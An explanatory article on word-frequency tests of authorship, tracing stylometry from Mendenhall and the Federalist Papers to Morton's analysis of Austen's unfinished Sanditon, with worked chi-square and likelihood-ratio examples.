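# Word-frequency tests of authorship, from Morton's study of Jane Austen to language models that imitate a named writer

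## What a word-frequency test of authorship compares

Stylometry measures writing style by counting features of a text, mostly to judge who wrote it. Almost any feature can be counted (word lengths, commas, pairs of letters), but some of the most successful tests count common words. Scholars have run them on anonymous essays and on novels, including *Sanditon*, which Jane Austen left unfinished and another writer completed. Lawyers have used stylometry in criminal trials. Researchers now apply it to prose that language models, the programs behind chatbots, write in the style of a named person.

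People usually use a word-frequency test when a text bears a person's name and someone has to decide whether that person wrote it. In 1983 the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper accepted a set of diaries as Adolf Hitler's. The paper turned out to be modern, and the ink had not existed in 1945. *Authorship Attribution* (Juola, 2008) discusses that case alongside *Imperial Hubris*, a 2004 book against American policy in the war on terror, whose anonymous author described himself as a senior intelligence official. Much of the book's authority depended on that description. Ink and paper could not help a reader check it, and they cannot help with an email, but a reader can still examine the wording.

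### Three different questions

"Is this really from her?" can mean several things, and a test built to answer one of them may answer another badly.

Authorship attribution means choosing the most likely writer of a text from a list of candidates. If five people could have written an unsigned memo, for example, the tester looks for the closest match among them. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, points out that in criminal work the police draw up the list, so the linguist's opinion holds only if the list is right. If the true writer is missing from it, a plain attribution test will still produce a name. Attribution also gets harder as the list grows. In one experiment by Luyckx and Daelemans, which Wang (2023) describes in the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a test based on counts of three-letter sequences identified the right writer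 about 80% of the time with two candidates and about 11% of the time with 145.

Authorship verification means deciding whether a particular person wrote a text, such as a signed letter, when the true writer may be anyone. Grant calls this structurally harder than choosing from a list. Finding the nearest of five candidates requires only a ranking, but verification requires a cut-off, and no principle fixes how close in style two texts must be to count as one person's work. The tester must also assume that the known writings represent how the person writes in general, which is a weak assumption when there is only one known letter.

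Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, treat detecting machine-written text as a separate problem from identifying an author, usually as a two-way choice between human and language model. A machine-text detector is a program that makes this choice, but it doesn't identify who wrote the text. Even a perfect detector would flag a genuine instruction that a company director had a chatbot tidy up, and would pass a false one that a swindler typed by hand.

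Grant, following the scholar Harold Love, distinguishes the person who puts a text's words together from the person who signs it off, though either can be said to have written it. A politician can honestly sign a speech by a staff writer. Word counts are evidence about whoever chose the words, so a mismatch between the speech and the politician's own letters would not be a sign of fraud.

### Why count common words

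Scholars who judged authorship by style used to work from checklists of habits they had noticed while reading, such as an odd noun or a pet phrase. Kestemont (2014), in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution*, explains the problems with this method. Such habits are rare and often belong to a subject or genre, so an author may not show them when writing about something else. Imitators also notice these habits and copy them first.

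The alternative is to count function words, which are common grammatical words such as "the", "an", "that" and "with". They depend little on the subject and are useful in practice because they occur so often. According to Juola, in the Brown corpus of slightly more than a million words of English, "the" appears 69,836 times, "of" 36,365 times, "burden" and "confused" 44 times each, and "farmhouses" once. At those rates, a letter of 1,000 words should contain about 70 instances of "the", but "burden" appears only about once in 23,000 words, so its absence from the letter is no evidence of who wrote it.

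Another supposed merit of function words is that a writer uses them at the same rate whatever the subject. *Detecting multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions using function words* (2011) quotes the standard example, that a writer should use "with" as often in cooking recipes as in news about the oil futures market.

Function words are also supposed to be hard for a writer to monitor. Kestemont describes an experiment in which people count the letter "f" in a short sentence. There are six, but most people find four or five because they pass over the one in "of". Readers likewise miss a doubled "the" when they would catch a doubled noun. These experiments tested readers, though, and writers may pay more attention. Kestemont says the idea needs much more research before it can be relied on for writing. It is even less certain for forgers, who have a motive to pay attention.

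The case for common words rests on the hypothesis that a person uses function words at rates that stay fairly steady from one text to the next, differ from other people's, and cannot easily be changed on purpose.

Some evidence supports the first two parts. Baayen and colleagues had eight Dutch literature students write nine texts each, in three genres and on fixed topics. Using only 60 function words, a program told pairs of students apart with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang reports that using 50 function words and eight punctuation marks raised accuracy to 88.1%. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a different test, in which researchers replaced every content word in eight authors' books with a placeholder and trained language models on what remained. The models reliably learned author-specific patterns for five of the eight authors.

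The claim that function words are independent of subject has less support. Mikros and Argiri studied Greek newspaper articles by two authors who both wrote about culture and politics, and four of the ten frequent function words they examined shifted significantly with topic. When they kept only 22 features that did not respond to topic, a program still named the right author 93% of the time, down from 96%, but could guess the topic no better than chance. Genre may be a bigger problem than topic. Nini (2023), in *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, concludes from research on varieties of English that, other things being equal, function words respond more strongly to genre than to author. Personal pronouns are affected most, since a diary is full of "I" whoever writes it, and many researchers delete them before counting.

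Researchers also disagree about which words belong on the list. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) notes that one famous study used 70 selected words, while others use the 100 or 200 most frequent words in a body of texts. A list chosen by frequency alone may include some words that depend on the subject.

### Rates, writers and reference texts

Texts differ in length, so testers compare a word's rate per thousand words, which is the number of times it occurs divided by the length of the text and multiplied by 1,000. Nini gives an example with two invented texts. Text A has 800 words, including 56 instances of "the" and 32 of "of". Text B has 900 words, including 27 instances of "the" and 90 of "of". Per thousand words, "the" occurs 70 times in A and 30 times in B, and "of" occurs 40 times in A and 100 times in B.

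That apparently large difference means little until the tester knows how much the rates vary within one person's writing. If Text A's author ranges from 25 to 75 instances of "the" per thousand words across her known letters, then Text B's rate for "the" is ordinary for her. Variation between writers matters just as much. A rate of 70 may match her average exactly and also match the rates of half the other people who write English. A word helps to identify a writer when each person uses it at a steady rate and that rate differs widely from person to person.

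Time alone can increase the variation within one writer's work. Cafiero and colleagues ran a verification program on books by six nineteenth-century French novelists, and Wang reports the results. The program gave an average probability of 0.949 that one person wrote both books when an author had published them within a year of each other, and 0.811 when they were fifteen years apart.

Word-frequency tests rest on the idea of an idiolect, the language habits of one individual. Grant traces the term to the linguist Bernard Bloch in 1948. Malcolm Coulthard, who gave linguistic evidence in several English appeals, later wrote that every native speaker has a distinct version of the language, but that nobody knew how much data it would take to characterise one. Others doubt the idea. According to Wang, Jack Grieve accepts that stylometry works but disputes what it detects. Grieve compared two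 columnists on the same newspaper. One told stories about past events and the other wrote expository prose with heavily modified nouns, and their function words differed accordingly. On that view, the counts reflect how a writer usually writes for a particular occasion, and they could change with the occasion.

How distinctive a writer must be depends on the question. Grant observes that choosing between two suspects requires only a difference between them. This can succeed even if neither has a unique idiolect. Verifying that a named person wrote a text, when anyone in the world could have written it, requires far more, because that person must be distinguishable from people the tester has never heard of.

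Testers therefore need two kinds of reference text: known writings by the named person, and a background set by other people that indicates what is ordinary. In one widely used method, a program repeatedly compares the questioned text with the named person's writings and with those of "impostors" from the background set, using a different random selection of features each time. It attributes the text to the named person only if that person's writings are consistently the closest match.

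A disputed text should be compared with other writers' texts of the same kind. *Authorship Verification based on the Likelihood Ratio of Grammar Models* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier test by Halvani that checked the same chat logs against different background sets. The method was right 92% of the time when the background set was other chat logs, 74% when it was blogs, and 54%, close to chance, when it was business emails or academic articles. Checking a text message against newspaper columns would probably reduce accuracy in a similar way.

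### Putting numbers on the comparison

The chi-square test checks whether two or more sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. In Nini's invented texts, "the" makes up 83 of the 1,700 words. If both texts used "the" at the same rate, Text A would have about 39 and Text B about 44. The actual counts are 56 and 27. The tester squares each gap between the actual and expected counts, divides by the expected count, does the same for the counts of all other words, and adds up the results. The total is 14.6, and chance alone would produce a total that large about once in 7,500 tries.

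The calculation does not support odds of 7,500 to one against a single author. It treats every word as an independent draw, though words in running prose depend on one another, and it ignores variation within a writer's work. A recipe and a love letter by the same person could easily fail the test. Long texts make the problem worse, because with enough words even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

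The likelihood ratio deals with this better because it compares two explanations. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose 40 in 100 of the named person's letters use "with" at least as often as the disputed letter does, and 10 in 100 letters by other people do. The ratio is 40/10, or 4. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, describe the top number as a measure of similarity and the bottom one as a measure of typicality. A close match on a habit that everyone shares gives a ratio near 1, which is almost no evidence for either hypothesis.

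Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the ratio by the prior odds, which are the odds before the evidence is considered. A ratio of 4 therefore does not by itself mean that she is four times as likely to have written the letter as not. If other facts had put the odds of her authorship at 1 to 9, the ratio raises them to 4 to 9, and she still probably did not write it. In court, the judge or jury decides the prior odds. Ghatpande and colleagues say that an expert's proper role is to report the strength of the evidence, and that asserting authorship outright goes beyond it. The Royal Statistical Society and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales are among the bodies that support this approach.

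AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a test separates two groups across many cases with known answers. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.79 means that a randomly chosen pair of texts by the same writer gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen pair by different writers 79% of the time.

That figure comes from a real experiment by Wegmann and colleagues on Reddit posts, as reported by Wang. The different-writer pairs could come from anywhere on the site, so the two writers were usually discussing different things. When the researchers took those pairs from within the same conversation, the AUC fell to 0.58. Choosing pairs this way is a form of topic control, which means designing a test so that writers or speakers cannot be told apart by their subject matter. Without it, a high AUC may mostly reflect what people write about.

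An AUC does not settle any single case either. To get a yes or no, someone must choose a threshold, and the test can then make two kinds of error. False acceptance is accepting a text as the named person's when someone else wrote it, such as a forged letter. False rejection is rejecting a text the named person did write, as when a bank turns away a customer's real letter. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections. Some programs can also decline to answer when a case is too close, which avoids some errors but leaves the case undecided.

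When forgeries are rare, a test with a low error rate can still reject more genuine messages than forged ones. If 20 of 2,000 messages are forged, and a test misclassifies 5% of forged messages and 5% of genuine ones, it stops 19 forgeries and misses one. It also rejects 99 genuine messages, so about five in six rejections are mistakes.

A 5% false acceptance rate may also be too low an estimate if the tester measured it on ordinary texts by strangers, who were not trying to sound like anyone else. The test may wrongly accept more texts by forgers, or by language models told to imitate the person whose name is on the letter.

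## The first counts, from word lengths to the Federalist Papers, 1851 to 1964

The first people to judge authorship by numbers counted letters rather than function words. In 1851 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan wrote to a clergyman about the Epistle to the Hebrews, which tradition credits to the apostle Paul but many scholars thought someone else had written. He suggested looking over the Greek of Hebrews and of Paul's other letters, ignoring the meaning, to judge whether Hebrews had longer words. Juola quotes his guess that "a little expenditure of money would settle questions of authorship this way".

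### Word lengths

T. C. Mendenhall, an American physicist, came across the idea about thirty years later and tried it on English prose. Mendenhall (1887), in *The Characteristic Curves of Composition*, thought an average discarded too much. A spectroscope identifies a chemical element by the fixed pattern of light it gives off when heated, and he hoped that each writer had a fixed "word-spectrum" in the same way. To draw one, he counted the letters in every word and plotted how many words in a thousand had one letter, two letters and so on. The first thousand words of *Oliver Twist* include 38 one-letter, 170 two-letter, 235 three-letter and 175 four-letter words, and the numbers fall after that except for a small rise at eleven letters.

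To show that the curve was better than an average, Mendenhall took two consecutive thousand-word passages from Thackeray's *Vanity Fair*. They contained 4,507 and 4,508 letters, so their average word lengths were almost identical, but one had 109 five-letter words and the other had 135. The curve showed a difference that the average did not, but since Thackeray wrote both passages, this difference was no help in telling authors apart. Mendenhall proposed counting more words and thought 100,000 would be enough to establish a writer's curve.

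Mendenhall's own counts were already discouraging. In samples of 10,000 words each, Dickens and Thackeray had nearly the same word-length curve, and each used exactly 85 eleven-letter words. Mendenhall put this down to accident. John Stuart Mill was easy to tell from both novelists because he used so many two-letter words, which Mendenhall traced to Mill's prepositions. So the clearest result in the study probably came from function words.

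A writer could also change the curve on purpose. Edward Atkinson, who wrote on labour questions, averaged 4.298 letters per word in two addresses to very different audiences, but 3.771 in a short article for which he made a special effort to use simple language. That drop is larger than the difference between his addresses and Mill's writing, which averaged 4.775. A character's name could also distort the curve. A friend who counted *A Christmas Carol* for Mendenhall found a surplus of seven-letter words wherever Scrooge appeared.

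Mendenhall later found that Christopher Marlowe's plays matched Shakespeare's curve about as well as Shakespeare's own plays matched one another. In 1904 *Characteristic Curves of Composition*, published in Popular Science Monthly, set out typical curves for light conversation, drama, fiction, essays and scientific prose, and argued that a curve reflected the kind of writing rather than the writer. Juola reports that later studies found average word length varied within one author's work and did not differ enough between authors to tell them apart. Juola also quotes one scholar's advice that any serious student of authorship should discard Mendenhall's method.

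### Sentence lengths and vocabulary

The British statistician Udny Yule measured sentence length instead. Yule (1939), in *On Sentence-Length as a Statistical Characteristic of Style in Prose*, took two samples of several hundred sentences from each of four essayists. Francis Bacon averaged 48.4 words per sentence in one sample and 48.5 in the other, while Macaulay averaged 22.8 and 21.4. Yule then analyzed *The Imitation of Christ*, a fifteenth-century devotional book that most scholars credit to the monk Thomas à Kempis and some early editions credit to Jean Gerson, chancellor of the University of Paris. In samples of about 1,200 sentences, the *Imitation* had 15 sentences longer than 50 words, Kempis's other works had 22, and Gerson's had 68.

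That is a respectable result, and it fits the other evidence for Kempis. Yule's other case was less clear. It concerned a pioneering seventeenth-century study of London's death records, published under John Graunt's name, that some people believed his friend Sir William Petty had written. The book averaged 47.5 words per sentence, against 66.1 and 60.2 in two samples of Petty's economic writing. But Yule also drew passages at random from Petty's works, and the 80 sentences that came from a plain description of Ireland averaged 34.8 words. Petty's sentence lengths therefore ranged from well below Graunt's average to well above it, depending on whether he was describing or arguing. Yule decided that a fair comparison needed writing that dealt "with the same sort of material in the same sort of way", and Petty had left nothing that matched Graunt closely.

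Yule also had trouble deciding what a sentence was. Printers often chose the punctuation in old books, and Petty's full stops did not always mark the end of a grammatical sentence. Yule counted one passage as a sentence of 257 words and admitted that another reader might make it 433 words.

In *The Statistical Study of Literary Vocabulary* (1944), Yule moved on to vocabulary and devised a measure called K. It is roughly 10,000 times the chance that two words picked at random from a text are the same, so a writer who often repeats a small stock of words gets a high K. Juola lists K and average sentence length among the measures that researchers proposed and largely dropped, because nobody showed that any of them separated authors reliably. K also ignores which words a writer repeats, so two people could have the same K even if one often uses "upon" and the other never does.

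### The words that Junius liked

Alvar Ellegård, a Swedish professor of English, went back to particular words to study Junius, the pen name of someone who attacked George III's government in letters to a London newspaper between 1769 and 1772. In *A statistical method for determining authorship* (1962), Ellegård listed 458 words, phrases and constructions that he thought Junius used more often than other writers of the time ("plus words") or less often ("minus words"). He measured the difference with a "distinctiveness ratio", a word's rate in Junius divided by its rate in the other writers. If Junius used a phrase three times in 10,000 words and the other writers used it once, the ratio would be 3.

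Ellegård looked for the 458 items in the writings of Sir Philip Francis, the leading suspect, and in a hundred texts of 10,000 words each. He did the counting by hand and used a computer only for the final statistics. He concluded that Francis was Junius, which is now the usual view among historians.

Coppens Ide, who surveyed computer studies of authorship in 1971, admired Ellegård's work but argued that a computer should have counted the complete vocabulary first, so that nobody's impressions decided which words to test. Ellegård had picked his words while reading the letters, relying on his knowledge of the period. Many of them turned out to be about as common in other political writing, and he had to run a second comparison against 100,000 words of it from the same newspaper.

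### The twelve disputed Federalist Papers

The Federalist Papers are essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788, under the shared name Publius, to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Historians agreed on who wrote most of them, but both Hamilton and Madison had a claim to twelve. Hamilton died after a duel in 1804, and Madison did not publish his own list of who wrote each essay until more than a decade later.

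In 1941 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and a colleague, Frederick Williams, compared Hamilton's and Madison's sentence lengths in the Federalist Papers. Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. Mosteller returned to the problem in the late 1950s, this time counting individual words. In a lecture that the Harvard Crimson reported in *Statistician Identifies Federalist Authors* (1959), he attributed ten of the twelve disputed papers to Madison and leaned towards Hamilton on No. 54.

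Mosteller and David Wallace published the full study as a book in 1964. Their shorter account, *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963), had reported that Madison very probably wrote all twelve disputed papers. The texts of known authorship came to about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. Some were from outside the Federalist series, including a long paper by Madison on neutral trade, which Mosteller and Wallace cut into twenty pieces.

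They chose words much more systematically than Ellegård had. One pool held 90 function words taken from a published list without regard to how well they separated the two men. For another, they started with an index of 6,700 different words, deleted those that seemed to depend on the subject, and kept those that the two men used at clearly different rates. They built a third by screening words in successive rounds on papers whose author was known. Removing overlaps left 165 words, which they cut to 30.

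Mosteller and Wallace were particularly wary of words such as "war", which was missing from 23 of the 48 Hamilton papers but appeared more than 14 times per thousand words in one of the others. The historian Douglass Adair had told them that Hamilton wrote "while" where Madison wrote "whilst". The best single word they found was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once in 6,000.

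### Working out the odds from "upon"

To turn a count into odds, they needed the probability of that count for each author. The Poisson distribution gives this for events that happen rarely, independently and at a steady average rate. If a text of a certain length should contain λ instances of a word on average, the probability of finding exactly x of them is

λ^x × e^(−λ) / x!

where e is about 2.718 and x! is x multiplied by every whole number below it. For a word that does not appear at all, the formula shrinks to e^(−λ).

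Take a paper of 2,000 words with no "upon" in it. Hamilton should have used the word about 6 times, so the probability that he used it zero times is e^(−6), or 0.0025. Madison should have used it about a third of a time on average, and his probability of zero is e^(−0.33), or 0.72. Dividing 0.72 by 0.0025 gives a likelihood ratio of about 290. The paper is 290 times more probable if Madison wrote it. (Rounding Madison's rate up to 0.2 per thousand words lowers the figure to about 270.)

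This assumes that Hamilton's rate for "upon" is the same in every paper. Mosteller and Wallace checked by cutting Hamilton's papers into 247 blocks of about 200 words. The Poisson distribution fitted "an", "any" and "upon" fairly well but fitted "his" badly, because "his" clusters in passages about a particular man. They therefore repeated the whole study with the negative binomial distribution, which lets a writer's rate vary from one piece to the next and so makes unusually high and low counts more probable. If Hamilton's rate for "upon" varied as much as it appears to in those blocks, his chance of writing 2,000 words without it would be about 0.024, ten times higher than before, and the likelihood ratio would drop from 290 to about 30.

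The change was even larger for some other words. In one of Madison's known papers, "according" gave odds of more than 13,000 to 1 in his favour under the Poisson model but about 12 to 1 under the negative binomial. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that the choice of distribution mattered far more than the other choices that critics of such methods usually complained about.

The rates were only estimates, and because words were chosen for the list partly for having different estimated rates, some of the difference would be luck. The word "also" appeared 26 times in the Hamilton texts and 80 times in the Madison texts, or 0.28 and 0.70 times per thousand words. Mosteller and Wallace used a pool of ordinary function words to work out how far apart two such authors' rates usually are, then moved the estimates for "also" closer together, to 0.31 and 0.67. This had much the same effect as adding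 ten instances of "also" to each man's count.

### Combining thirty words

Mosteller and Wallace left the prior odds to the reader and concentrated on the likelihood ratio, since a large enough ratio outweighs almost any starting opinion. If a historian began with odds of 1,000 to 1 for Hamilton, a likelihood ratio of a million to one for Madison would change those odds to 1,000 to 1 for Madison.

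The simplest way to reach a large ratio is to multiply the ratios for separate words. This is correct only if the counts of different words are independent for a given author, and in ordinary prose they are not. "Upon" and "on" often compete for the same place in a sentence, so a writer who avoids "upon" will tend to use "on" more, and treating the two as separate evidence counts part of the same habit twice. Suppose two words each favour Madison by 10 to 1 but always rise and fall together. Multiplying them gives 100 to 1, but the second word adds no evidence, so the odds should still be 10 to 1. Across thirty words, even small overlaps can build up. Correlations between words can also make the multiplied odds too small.

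Mosteller and Wallace multiplied the odds from different words as if the words were independent, then corrected the result. They worked with the natural logarithm of the odds, which let them add up the evidence from each word, and estimated that correlation between words had inflated this figure by about 9%. They took off roughly another 15% because they had used a single best estimate for each word's rate instead of averaging over all the plausible ones. These cuts to the logarithm lowered the odds for Madison on No. 55, the weakest case, from about 330 to 1 to 80 to 1, and on No. 56 from about 6,000 to 1 to 800 to 1.

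For the other ten papers the odds before correction were above half a million to 1, including No. 54, on which Mosteller had earlier leaned towards Hamilton. He and Wallace were surprised that a group of very common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") contributed more to the odds than "upon", and more than the rare words that only Hamilton or only Madison tended to use.

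They did not take the enormous odds literally. Hamilton might have drafted a paper that Madison then rewrote, though they thought this unlikely, and the calculations could contain errors. The text was not entirely reliable either. An "upon" in the newspaper version of No. 58 was missing from the book edition they used, and restoring it cut the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16.

Their main check was to score the known papers as if they were disputed. The negative binomial model, with their main settings, assigned all 98 to the correct author. This overstates the method's accuracy a little, since the word rates came from the same papers. They also ran a simpler test with a stricter check, choosing and weighting 20 words using half the known papers, then trying them on the other half. The gap between the two authors' average scores fell from 6.9 standard deviations (a measure of how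 widely scores spread) to 4.5, and most of the words they had suspected of depending on the subject became nearly useless. This simpler test also favoured Madison for the disputed papers, except No. 55, which it scored slightly on Hamilton's side.

### What made the case easy

Almost all later studies of the papers, including tests by machine-learning programs, have agreed with Mosteller and Wallace, according to Juola, though some scholars have sharply criticised both the original work and its successors. Juola calls the papers an almost perfect test-bed. There were only two serious candidates, and both had written many undisputed essays in the same series, at the same time, on the same subject and for the same newspapers. Yule had looked for that kind of match for Graunt and could not find it. The disputed papers were also fairly long, mostly around 2,000 words.

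Mosteller and Wallace expected most choices between two authors to be easier than the Federalist case, because Hamilton and Madison had both mastered the same ornate eighteenth-century essay style. They said that choosing among many authors would need new ideas.

Their method also could not attribute writing to anyone other than Hamilton or Madison. No. 20, one of three papers that the two men wrote together, gave unusually weak odds for Madison. Its short length accounts for some of that, but Madison's notes suggested that he had borrowed much of it from other writers, possibly including the diplomat Sir William Temple. Mosteller and Wallace therefore could not tell whether the odds were weak because of Hamilton's words or Temple's.

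## Morton's tests, from Paul's letters to the completed Sanditon

In the early 1960s A. Q. Morton, a Church of Scotland minister, used a computer to count the words in Paul's letters, as De Morgan had hoped someone would. Over the next twenty years he and Sidney Michaelson, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, developed a method that they thought would work on almost any kind of prose. Morton tried it on Greek authors, Victorian magazine articles, Shakespeare and Jane Austen.

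### Paul's letters

Morton built on a study of sentence length in Greek that W. C. Wake published in 1957. Horton (1987), in *The Effectiveness of the Stylometry of Function Words*, a doctoral thesis that Michaelson supervised, praises Wake's care. Wake measured many texts of undisputed authorship before any disputed ones. He also compared two modern editions and found that differences in the editors' punctuation mattered less than the ordinary variation between samples. He found that a miscalculation by Yule had made samples of Coleridge look more different than they were. Plato's sentence lengths varied more than those of other Greek authors, which Wake attributed to the dialogue form, small samples and changes over Plato's career.

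Morton also counted common words such as *kai*, the Greek for "and". He concluded that Paul wrote Romans, the two letters to the Corinthians, Galatians and probably the short letter to Philemon, and that other people wrote the remaining letters traditionally credited to him. The result drew attention in the newspapers, and scholars argued over it. The letters differ in purpose and length, however, so a difference between two of them might come from the kind of writing rather than a different author. Romans is a sustained argument of about 7,000 words, while Philemon is a personal note of fewer than 350.

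By a widely repeated account, John Ellison, an American clergyman who had used a computer to compile a concordance of the Bible, replied to Morton by running the same sort of test on James Joyce. It indicated that five people had written *Ulysses* and that none of them had written *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. Joyce was a hard case for the test, since he deliberately changed style from chapter to chapter and Morton had devised his tests for Greek. But Ellison's reasoning was sound, because a test that splits one man's novel among five authors gives only weak evidence that several people wrote Paul's letters.

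### Positions, neighbours and pairs

Greek marks a word's role in the sentence by its ending, which leaves writers fairly free to move words around. Morton and Michaelson therefore began to count common words in the first, second, last but one and last places in a sentence. In 1974 they adapted the method to English to give evidence in court. Morton set out the English version in his 1978 book *Literary Detection*, and a report he wrote with Michaelson and Neil Hamilton-Smith that year covers much of the same material.

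Graves (2005), in *Vocabulary Profiles of Letters and Novels of Jane Austen and her Contemporaries*, quotes Morton's definition of stylometry as a science that can show that "one particular person is responsible for the composition rather than any other person". This is a claim to verify authorship, which is much stronger than a claim to choose between two candidates such as Hamilton and Madison.

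Morton used a habit to test authorship only if it met three conditions. The habit had to involve a choice that every author makes often, the tester had to be able to count it, and it could not change with subject, age or reasonable differences in literary form.

- **Position in the sentence.** The tester counts how often a common word comes first or last, for example how many sentences begin with "and".
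- **Neighbouring words, or collocations.** The tester counts how often one common word directly follows another. If a writer uses "and" 200 times and puts "the" after it 30 times, the rate is 15%. Morton also allowed a gap, so that "and with the" could count as "and", any word, "the".
- **Proportional pairs.** The tester takes two words, such as "no" and "not" or "this" and "that", and works out what share of their combined total belongs to one of them.

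Collocations were the most original part of the English method. They don't depend on punctuation, which editors and printers change. Morton and his colleagues also argued that a collocation varied less within one writer's work, and more between writers, than either word did on its own.

To score a habit, Morton applied a chi-square test to four counts. In a later study of Shakespeare, sentences beginning with "the" made up 10 of 644 in one play and 41 of 560 in another. If both plays had the same rate, the expected numbers would be about 27 and 24. The chi-square value for the difference is 24.57. The threshold for significance at the 5% level in a table of this size is 3.84, which chance would exceed about 5% of the time if the rates were equal.

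To test a disputed text, Morton first found habits that did not differ significantly among the candidate's known writings. He then combined those writings, compared them with the disputed text one habit at a time, and counted the significant differences. He concluded that one person could have written everything if there were very few, and that someone else had written the disputed text if there were many. Horton points out that there was no rule for cases in between.

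### Habits that failed

Morton and his colleagues tested the habits on about 215,000 words of modern English. The samples included two novels that Walter Scott wrote fifteen years apart, an early and a late novel by Henry James, and three novels by John Fowles. Most of the habits were consistent within each writer's work, and the team looked for reasons why several were not.

In Scott's *The Antiquary*, five habits varied too much from chapter to chapter. One was starting a sentence with "and", which depended on the amount of dialogue. That variation disappeared when they took the chapters in pairs. "Of the" tended to come in runs, so they counted each run as one occurrence. In *Castle Dangerous*, the pair "any" and "all" varied until they counted the Scots form "a'" as "all". *Literary Detection* attributes the variation in Fowles's use of "it is" to differences in how much of each novel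 is in the past tense, while the joint report attributes it to the many uses of "it's" in *The Magus*.

Each of these repairs is reasonable, but the team could make them only because it knew that one person had written the samples. With a disputed text, a habit that fails might be an anomaly to explain away or a sign of a second author, and no one can tell which from the counts alone. This problem arises in the example of "the" at the start of a sentence, where the two plays were *Titus Andronicus* and *Pericles*. The Shakespeare scholar G. Harold Metz, working with Morton, reported no significant difference between them in any habit common enough for a useful test, but the chi-square value of 24.57 is plainly significant, and Metz's article did not explain it.

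Running many tests also raises the chance of a false positive. At the 5% level, about one test in twenty will be significant by chance even when one person wrote both texts, so twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result.

### The two halves of *Sanditon*

Jane Austen died in 1817, leaving *Sanditon* unfinished. Moon and Gunther (2024), in *Document Author Classification Using Parsed Language Structure*, put her draft at twelve chapters and about 24,000 words. Several people wrote endings for it. The best known, published in 1975 under the name "Another Lady", was by an admirer of Austen who tried to match her style.

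The completed *Sanditon* was a nearly ideal test of authorship, because nobody disputed who had written which part, and the admirer who finished it kept Austen's story and characters and tried hard to sound like her. Morton first checked that Austen's habits of word use were consistent across two chapters each from *Sense and Sensibility*, *Emma* and her part of *Sanditon*. He then compared them with two chapters by the admirer. According to Horton, nine habits differed significantly. Morton and his colleagues took this as strong support for the idea that such habits are subconscious, and that even a successful imitator cannot easily copy them.

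Two modern writers collaborated on new Sherlock Holmes novels, and Morton's tests similarly distinguished both writers' chapters from a genuine Holmes story. The tests also matched an article by one of the two to the chapters he had written and not to his partner's.

Statistics textbooks still reprint the Austen counts for six words. Stanford's lecture notes *Hypothesis testing for categorical data* (2016) list chapters 1 and 6 of *Sanditon* as Austen's and chapters 12 and 24 as the admirer's. Austen's draft has twelve chapters, so Morton's edition presumably divided her text differently.

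| Word | *Sense and Sensibility* | *Emma* | *Sanditon* (Austen) | *Sanditon* (admirer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 147 | 186 | 101 | 83 |
| an | 25 | 26 | 11 | 29 |
| this | 32 | 39 | 15 | 15 |
| that | 94 | 105 | 37 | 22 |
| with | 59 | 74 | 28 | 43 |
| without | 18 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 375 | 440 | 202 | 196 |

These counts cover only six words, so the test compares the proportions in which each writer used them, not their rates per thousand words. A writer who used all six twice as often as Austen, in the same proportions, would pass.

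### Working the test

The first step is to compare Austen's three texts with one another. Together they contain 1,017 instances of the six words, of which 38 are "without". *Emma* has 440 of the 1,017, so if Austen's proportions never changed, it should have about 16.4 instances of "without" (38 × 440 / 1,017). It has 10, and that difference adds about 2.5 to the chi-square value, which totals 12.27 for all eighteen counts.

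Whether 12.27 is large depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of counts that could still vary once the row and column totals are fixed. Six words and three texts give 5 × 2, or 10. Chance alone would then produce a value of 12.27 or more about 27% of the time, so the counts show no sign that Austen's habits changed between the three texts. Her habits may still have changed, because small samples can hide real differences.

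Since Austen's texts are consistent, the second step is to combine them and compare the total with the admirer's chapters. *Categorical Data Analysis*, a chapter of university course notes, works through this comparison. The admirer's chapters contain 196 of the 1,213 instances of the six words in all four texts, or 16.2%. If she used the words in the same proportions as Austen, her chapters should contain about 16.2% of the instances of each word.

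| Word | Admirer: actual | Admirer: expected | Austen: actual | Austen: expected | Share of chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 83 | 83.5 | 434 | 433.5 | 0.00 |
| an | 29 | 14.7 | 62 | 76.3 | 16.58 |
| this | 15 | 16.3 | 86 | 84.7 | 0.13 |
| that | 22 | 41.7 | 236 | 216.3 | 11.09 |
| with | 43 | 33.0 | 161 | 171.0 | 3.65 |
| without | 4 | 6.8 | 38 | 35.2 | 1.36 |

The chi-squared total is 32.81 with 5 degrees of freedom, far above the 11.07 needed for significance at the 5% level. If every word were an independent draw, chance would produce a total this large about once in 240,000 tries. The admirer used "an" about twice as often as expected and "that" about half as often, and these two words account for 27.7 of the total.

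The word "a" contributes almost nothing. This fits what Graves found when he searched millions of word lists for those that best separated Austen from her contemporaries Fanny Burney and Maria Edgeworth. Very common words such as "a", "and" and "the" did badly because most writers use them at similar rates, and prepositions and adverbs did much better.

A stricter comparison leaves out the other two novels and compares Austen's chapters of *Sanditon* with the admirer's, so that the setting and characters are the same. Stanford does this with a close relative of the chi-square test and gets 19.8 with 5 degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a value that large about once in 700 tries. The two writers still differ, but the evidence is weaker, mainly because there is much less of Austen's writing to compare.

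### How much the difference proves

Both probabilities are too small because words in prose do not occur independently. Horton notes that in *The Antiquary* Scott keeps calling one character "The Old Man", which inflates the count for "the" followed by an adjective. Such clustering makes large chi-square values more common than the test assumes.

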